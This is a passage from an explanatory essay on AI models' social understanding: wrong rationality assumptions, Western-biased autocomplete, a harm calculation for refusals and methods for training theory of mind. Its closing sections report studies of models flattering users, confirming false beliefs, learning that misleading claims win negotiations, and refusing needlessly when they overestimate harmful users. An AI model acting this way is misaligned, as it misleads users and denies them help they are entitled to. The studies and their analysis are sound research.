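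The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 overstates the error somewhat. The model gave a single answer to each problem, while the human data are the share of people who chose each option. Even if the majority always chose the option with the higher expected value, these percentages could not correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no rule. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.87, which is still well above the 0.48 found for people.

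People make a similar mistake about one another. In another task, the models saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each showed a liking for a particular sweet. Choosing it over two others, for example, shows more than choosing it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's, and both were close to what someone would infer by assuming the chooser was rational. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambles, so it isn't clear that a human adviser would have done better than GPT-4o. But a system that assumes people are rational will draw wrong conclusions from their mistakes. If a customer picks an expensive phone plan because she misread the price, the system will conclude that she values the extra data.

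AI models can also lose games by assuming that people are more logical than they are. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, studied how models play a game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100. In a common version, the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Perfectly logical players who expected everyone else to be perfectly logical would all choose 0, but real players don't. If the average is 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who chose 5 because they expected more logical opponents guessed too low. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost in this way, whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality,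 study finds*.

Studies of newer models have mostly examined the models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. But Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that context sways models as it sways people. Across 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the more expensive of two products when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade as when it suggested a practical purchase. Neither result shows what these models expect of people, since a model can be swayed by context and still assume that its users won't be.

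### Applying one culture's expectations to everyone

Autocomplete predicts what someone is about to write, often from only a few words. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested what happens when these predictions suit one group of users better than another. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, then draft an email asking their boss for leave. About half the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

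The prompt to GPT-4o didn't mention a country. Its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. In a preliminary check, it defaulted to Western suggestions whether or not the researchers told it to give American ones, much as models default to an American profile when asked about norms. But when the text already contained Indian details, the suggestions became Indian too. GPT-4o therefore had some of the relevant knowledge, and its suggestions were wrong because it had too little information about the writer.

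A wrong guess of this kind can change what people write. Agarwal and colleagues found that suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, even when describing their own food and festivals. On average, 53 percent of the text in Indian participants' essays came from suggestions, compared with 42 percent for Americans. Someone who meant to write about Diwali can easily delete "Christmas", but it is harder to notice that a suggested phrase explains Diwali as though to a foreigner.

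The evidence that the suggestions suited Indians less well is weaker. Indian participants changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 percent of tasks, compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference significant, but they tested it on 100 resamples of the same data, which can make a small difference look certain. With only 144 Indian and 116 American tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, which is larger than the difference. Overall, suggestions cut task time by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans. The conclusion that Americans gained more refers to the gain per accepted suggestion.

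Moderation filters have the same difficulty with dialects and with reclaimed words, which members of a group may use affectionately although outsiders use them as insults. A filter that applies the outsiders' meaning to everyone treats friends greeting each other as hostile. The words alone aren't enough to determine what the writer meant, and a filter that processes one post at a time may not have information about who is talking to whom.

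### Misattribution or justified caution

A cautious reply doesn't reveal what a system has inferred about the user. Similarly, airport staff may search a passenger's bag because they search every bag, or because his surname made them suspicious. Only the second reason involves a judgment about him, but someone who sees just that one search can't tell which reason applies.

Uncertainty about the user can't justify refusing to say where to buy a can of coke, which is a soft drink whoever is asking. The wording of the fireworks question, however, leaves the purpose open, and a user's claim to be a technician would add little evidence because anyone can make it. In that case, a system may be right to hold back even if it correctly believes that the user is almost certainly honest.

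Whether it should hold back depends on how much harm each of the two errors does. Suppose 100,000 people ask a question and 10 of them intend harm. Refusing an honest user does 1 unit of harm, and giving a full answer to someone who intends harm does L units. A limited answer does 0.2 units of harm to each honest user and reduces the harm from each malicious user by 90 percent. The table shows the total harm when everyone gets the same response.

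| Cost of helping one harmful user (L) | Answer fully | Answer in part | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,998 | 99,990 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 29,998 | 99,990 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 119,998 | 99,990 |

The best policy is to answer fully in the first row, partly in the second and not at all in the third, even though 99.99 percent of users are honest in all three. Refusing in the third row is therefore a precaution and does not misattribute bad intent to the user. It would do so if the system told the user that the request was criminal.

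Now suppose the system overestimates the share of harmful users a hundredfold and puts it at 1 in 100. When L is 1,000, it will calculate a loss of 1,000,000 from a full answer, 119,800 from a partial one and 99,000 from a refusal, so it will refuse. Refusing actually causes a loss of 99,990, ten times the loss from answering in full. The system weighed the losses correctly, and its only error was its estimate of how many users are harmful.

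Real harms are much harder to estimate. L depends on how much the reply adds to what anyone could find in a library, and a total doesn't show who is harmed. A single mistaken refusal is a small nuisance, but a biologist or a speaker of a minority dialect may face one every day.

The choice is easier with autocomplete, because a system with no information about the writer can wait before suggesting anything. Agarwal and colleagues' participants accepted only 9.2 percent of suggestions in the first third of a task, compared with 15.9 percent in the last third. They would have lost little if the system had withheld the earliest suggestions, and a writer might have mentioned Diwali before the first one appeared.

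## Training models to be more socially aware, and what it costs

Developers who want a chatbot to understand people better can change its prompt or retrain it. Changing the prompt takes little effort and doesn't alter the model's parameters. Retraining can teach the model something new but can also damage its existing abilities.

### Adding the missing inference to the prompt

The simplest method is to tell the model what kind of message it has received. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, sorted indirect messages into implied questions, implied requests for guidance ("My laptop is slow and keeps crashing"), and expressions of feeling that call for acknowledgement ("I feel so relieved today"). They wrote 30 messages and had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2 7B, answer each one with and without a short definition of its class. 84 people rated the replies from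 1 to 5. The table shows how much the definition raised the average rating.

| What the message implies | Relevance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A request for guidance | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| A feeling | +0.36 | +0.33 |
| A question | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

In a follow-up, 29 people compared pairs of replies side by side and chose the one written with the definition 67.6 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates the preference, because the researchers drew the ten pairs from cases where the earlier ratings had differed by more than two points.

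The definition also spares the model the hardest part of the task, classifying each message, which a deployed system would have to do itself. When Hota and Jokinen asked models to classify the messages, GPT-4o matched the most common human label on 26 of the 30, but GPT-3.5 matched it on only 10, the number expected from guessing among three classes. A model that inaccurate would give itself the wrong instructions for most messages.

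Zhang and colleagues' NORMCRAFT system applies the same idea to social norms. One model, the generator, writes down the norms that apply to a request, and a second model, the responder, receives them before it answers. If a user asks for advice about sunscreen, for example, the generator may add local expectations about clothing. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on 1,290 scenarios built from 610 norms in 124 countries and regions. For 340 of those norms, the training data included one scenario in which nobody had acted yet, one in which someone followed the norm and one in which someone broke it. This trains the generator to distinguish what people should do from what they do in a given scenario.

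The responder was Qwen3.5-4B throughout. The first two columns come from a set of cultural questions called SafeWorld, and all figures are percentages.

| How the responder answered | Replies with a relevant norm | Norm statements that were relevant | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 52.4 | 31.7 | 94.0 |
| After reasoning first | 57.6 | 37.7 | 93.9 |
| With norms from an untrained 9B generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 94.6 |
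| With norms from the trained 9B generator | 76.8 | 53.2 | 97.7 |

Asking for the norms, before any training, produced 20 points of the 24-point gain in the first column. The generator's larger size doesn't explain this, because the unmodified 4B model reached 75.4 percent when it wrote the norms for itself. This suggests that the model already contained most of the knowledge it needed, but a general instruction to reason first did not bring it out. Training added more to the second column than to the first, but human annotators who checked 50 scenarios found no reliable difference between the trained generator and an untrained one that had seen three examples.

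*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which accuracy on theory-of-mind tests tended to fall as models reasoned for longer, and larger reasoning budgets made o3 and o4-mini worse. A more structured method did better with shorter reasoning. In this method, the model proposes several hypotheses about what a character thinks, then reweighs them as the character acts.

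### Training on explanations and belief stories

If a model can't make an inference even when prompted, developers can train it on examples. *Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) examines whether those examples should include explanations. In one example, someone asks "Can you make a cake?" and gets the reply "Can birds fly?" The reply means yes, and the explanation is that it is a rhetorical question with an obvious answer.

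Three small models were trained by supervised fine-tuning and by preference training, each with and without explanations. The models were evaluated by their average F1 scores on three sets of indirect answers.

| | Untrained | Fine-tuned on answers | Fine-tuned with explanations | Preference-trained on answers | Preference-trained with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
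| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

Adding explanations to the training raised scores by about 11 points on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 37.5 to a loss of 4.3. The largest gain is partly an artefact, because fine-tuning on answers alone had made Llama worse. The best result still put a model with 2 billion parameters level with Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 93.1 without this training. The loss came from preference training on Gemma. Sravanthi and colleagues suspect this happened because Gemma had not had preference training before. The wrong explanations also came from only 50 templates, so the model may have learned to avoid their wording instead of their reasoning.

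*Explore Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a program, ExploreToM, to generate stories for training theory of mind. The program combines simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact, and updates what every character knows after each one. It can therefore produce the right answer to any question about the characters' beliefs, and a person who checked 100 of its answers agreed with 99. It also searches for the sequences of actions that are hardest for models.

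Training Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 questions about such stories raised its score from 68 to 95 percent on ToMi, a set of Sally-Anne stories, and from 30 to 59 percent on Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs about beliefs. The model improved less on BigToM, from 75 to 81 percent, and did not improve on FANToM's long conversations, where it stayed below 1 percent. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to length, since the training stories had at most 300 tokens and FANToM's conversations can exceed 1,000. That is plausible, but the gains were also largest on the tests most like the training data. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 69 to 67 percent.

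One of their side results helps explain why ordinary text may be poor training data for theory of mind. When they assembled stories from random actions, at least 78 percent ended with no difference between the characters' beliefs that any question could reveal. Llama's score on ToMi rose most when every training story contained such a difference, which most news articles presumably lack.

### Practising in simulated conversations

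SOTOPIA is a simulated environment in which two models play characters with private goals, such as borrowing money or settling an argument, and a third model scores the conversation. Several groups use it for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The difficulty is that a single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o read the finished conversation and rate how much each remark contributed, from 0 to 1. The reward for remark t is

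rₜ = G × Aₜ,

where G is the score for the conversation and Aₜ is the remark's contribution. A remark with a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 9 earns 4.5. They calculated similar rewards for maintaining the relationship and for learning something, and combined them all. The trained model scored 8.31 out of 10 for reaching its goals, and 7.17 on a harder set.

Successors soon followed. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing out a joint result, to divide the credit among remarks. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports goal scores 7.32 percent higher than GPT-4o's. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on whole conversations instead of single remarks, rewarding rapport early on, progress towards the goal in the middle and a good ending. Goal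 achievement rose by an average of 9.2 points across four benchmarks.

The comparison with Sotopia-RL shows the effect a badly balanced reward can have. In the table, Qwen2.5-7B talks to a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B. The relationship score measures whether the conversation left the two characters on better terms.

| Speaker | Goal achieved (%) | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 44.6 | 32.1 |
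| Qwen2.5-7B with Sotopia-RL | 49.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with SocialRL | 56.7 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5.5 without this training | 75.3 | 40.1 |

Sotopia-RL slightly improved how well the model achieved its goals but nearly halved the relationship score. The relationship score rose slightly when the partner was Qwen2.5-7B, so the training doesn't always lower it. GPT-5.5 outperformed every trained model without this kind of training, which suggests that these methods are mainly useful for small models.

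Models play both characters and the judge in these experiments, so a model may be learning what other models reward. It may also learn to deceive. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can win a negotiation, and honesty is not among the six qualities that SocialRL rewards.

### Whether users notice

Most of these studies measure success with the kind of test they trained for. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, instead asked whether better theory of mind makes a model more useful to talk to. They applied four methods to Llama 3.1 8B and three of them to GPT-4o:

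- Foresee and reflect, a prompt that asks the model to anticipate the user's needs and next questions.
- Perspective-taking, a prompt that asks it to work out what the user knows and wants.
- Fine-tuning on ExploreToM stories, rewritten so that one of the characters is "I".
- Reinforcement learning on similar stories (Llama only).

The models then held simulated conversations with users who wanted emotional support or help with mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding or editing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the question-answering conversations, then scores for two sets of support conversations, one about mental health.

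| | Correct answers | Mental health, overall | Mental health, ethics | Emotional support, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4 | 7.37 | 5.85 | 5.92 |
| with foresee and reflect | 71.0 | 7.39 | 5.72 | 6.06 |
| with perspective-taking | 69.9 | 7.49 | 5.80 | 6.08 |
| with fine-tuning | 69.6 | 7.36 | 5.58 | 5.77 |
| with reinforcement learning | 70.8 | 7.38 | 5.50 | 5.52 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 7.37 | 6.24 | 6.11 |
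| with foresee and reflect | 83.4 | 7.58 | 6.42 | 6.32 |
| with perspective-taking | 82.6 | 7.58 | 6.28 | 6.20 |
| with fine-tuning | 83.3 | 7.40 | 6.47 | 6.25 |

No method significantly improved mathematics, coding or editing. In the question-answering tests, the only significant change was a drop in Llama's physics score from 74.8 to 68.2 percent after fine-tuning. In the support conversations, the prompts raised GPT-4o's scores by only about 0.2 points overall, mostly by making it a better and more empathetic listener.

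Both ways of retraining Llama significantly lowered its ethics scores in both sets. Gong and colleagues say safety scores also fell significantly in both sets, but in their figures the retrained models' safety scores fell by about 0.1 points in the emotional-support set and rose by 0.08 to 0.16 in the mental-health set.

They also recruited 100 people, who each chose a personal topic, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and ranked anonymous replies over three rounds. The modified models ranked slightly better on average, but the differences were far from significant. With GPT-4o, the average rank ranged from 2.43 for perspective-taking to 2.56 for fine-tuning, while random ranking would give each version 2.5. After each round, the conversation continued from the reply the person liked best, so the test could not measure whether any version builds up an understanding of someone over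 several turns.

The results don't prove that better theory of mind is useless to users, because most of the methods barely improved it. On the story test that Gong and colleagues adapted from Hi-ToM, the methods they report raised Llama's score from 33.5 to at most 38.8 percent and GPT-4o's from 49.0 to at most 52.0. On their version of ToMi, perspective-taking lowered both models' scores. The exception is reinforcement learning, which raised Llama's score on ToMi from 61 to 81 percent but still didn't help users. A physics question also gives a model little to infer about the person asking it. The study appeared in May 2026 but used two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody has repeated it on the leading models of late 2026.

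### Flattery, warmth and stereotypes

A system that can predict what people want to hear can also say it to please them. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much, which a model can do without agreeing to anything false. Across 11 models, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did, both in ordinary requests for advice and in accounts of clear wrongdoing from a Reddit forum. When the researchers presented a conflict from each side in turn, the models told both parties they were not at fault 48 percent of the time.

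Training models to be warmer can also make them less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, fine-tuned five models to write warmer replies. The warm models made more errors on factual and medical questions and were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They also confirmed users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Standard benchmarks showed little of this decline. Training the same models to be cold did not have this effect, so retraining alone can't be the cause.

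Supplying norms by country brings a different risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that their generator could present a country as culturally uniform or turn a common practice into an obligation, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Their main scores can't detect these errors. If 70 percent of people in a country follow a dress custom and the system mentions it to everyone who asks about sunscreen, every reply would count as containing a relevant norm, including the 30 percent that went to people who don't follow the custom. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users correct a generated norm or decline advice based on it.

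### Whether the fault lies in the aim

Defenders of this research can reply that flattery and manipulation result from bad goals rather than from understanding people well. A con artist may understand a patient as well as a good doctor does, but that is not a reason for doctors to understand their patients less.

Much of the evidence on flattery supports the view that the problem lies more in what training rewards than in what models understand. A model that tells both sides of a quarrel that they are right can't simply be ignorant of the norm, since its verdict changes with the person asking. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warm, but the training didn't require the models to understand people better. SocialRL, which changed what training rewarded and how, achieved more of its goals than Sotopia-RL and did less harm to the relationship.

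The reply doesn't explain every drawback. Llama's ethics scores fell after training on stories about who knows where an object is, even though these stories contain no flattery or bad purpose. GPT-4o's scores rose after fine-tuning on the same kind of story, so learning about beliefs doesn't itself make a model less ethical. More likely, narrow training disturbs other abilities in a small model. The small responder that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned also got worse at multiple-choice questions. The reply doesn't explain stereotyping either, because a system that applies a national custom to someone who doesn't follow it has misunderstood that person, even if its purpose is good.

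Even when the fault lies in a model's aim, better social understanding makes the model more effective at pursuing it. For example, o3 persuaded far more people when it had information about what they valued. Cheng and colleagues found that the human preferences used to train models already reward social sycophancy, so a developer who improves a model's understanding of people without changing that reward should expect more skilful flattery.
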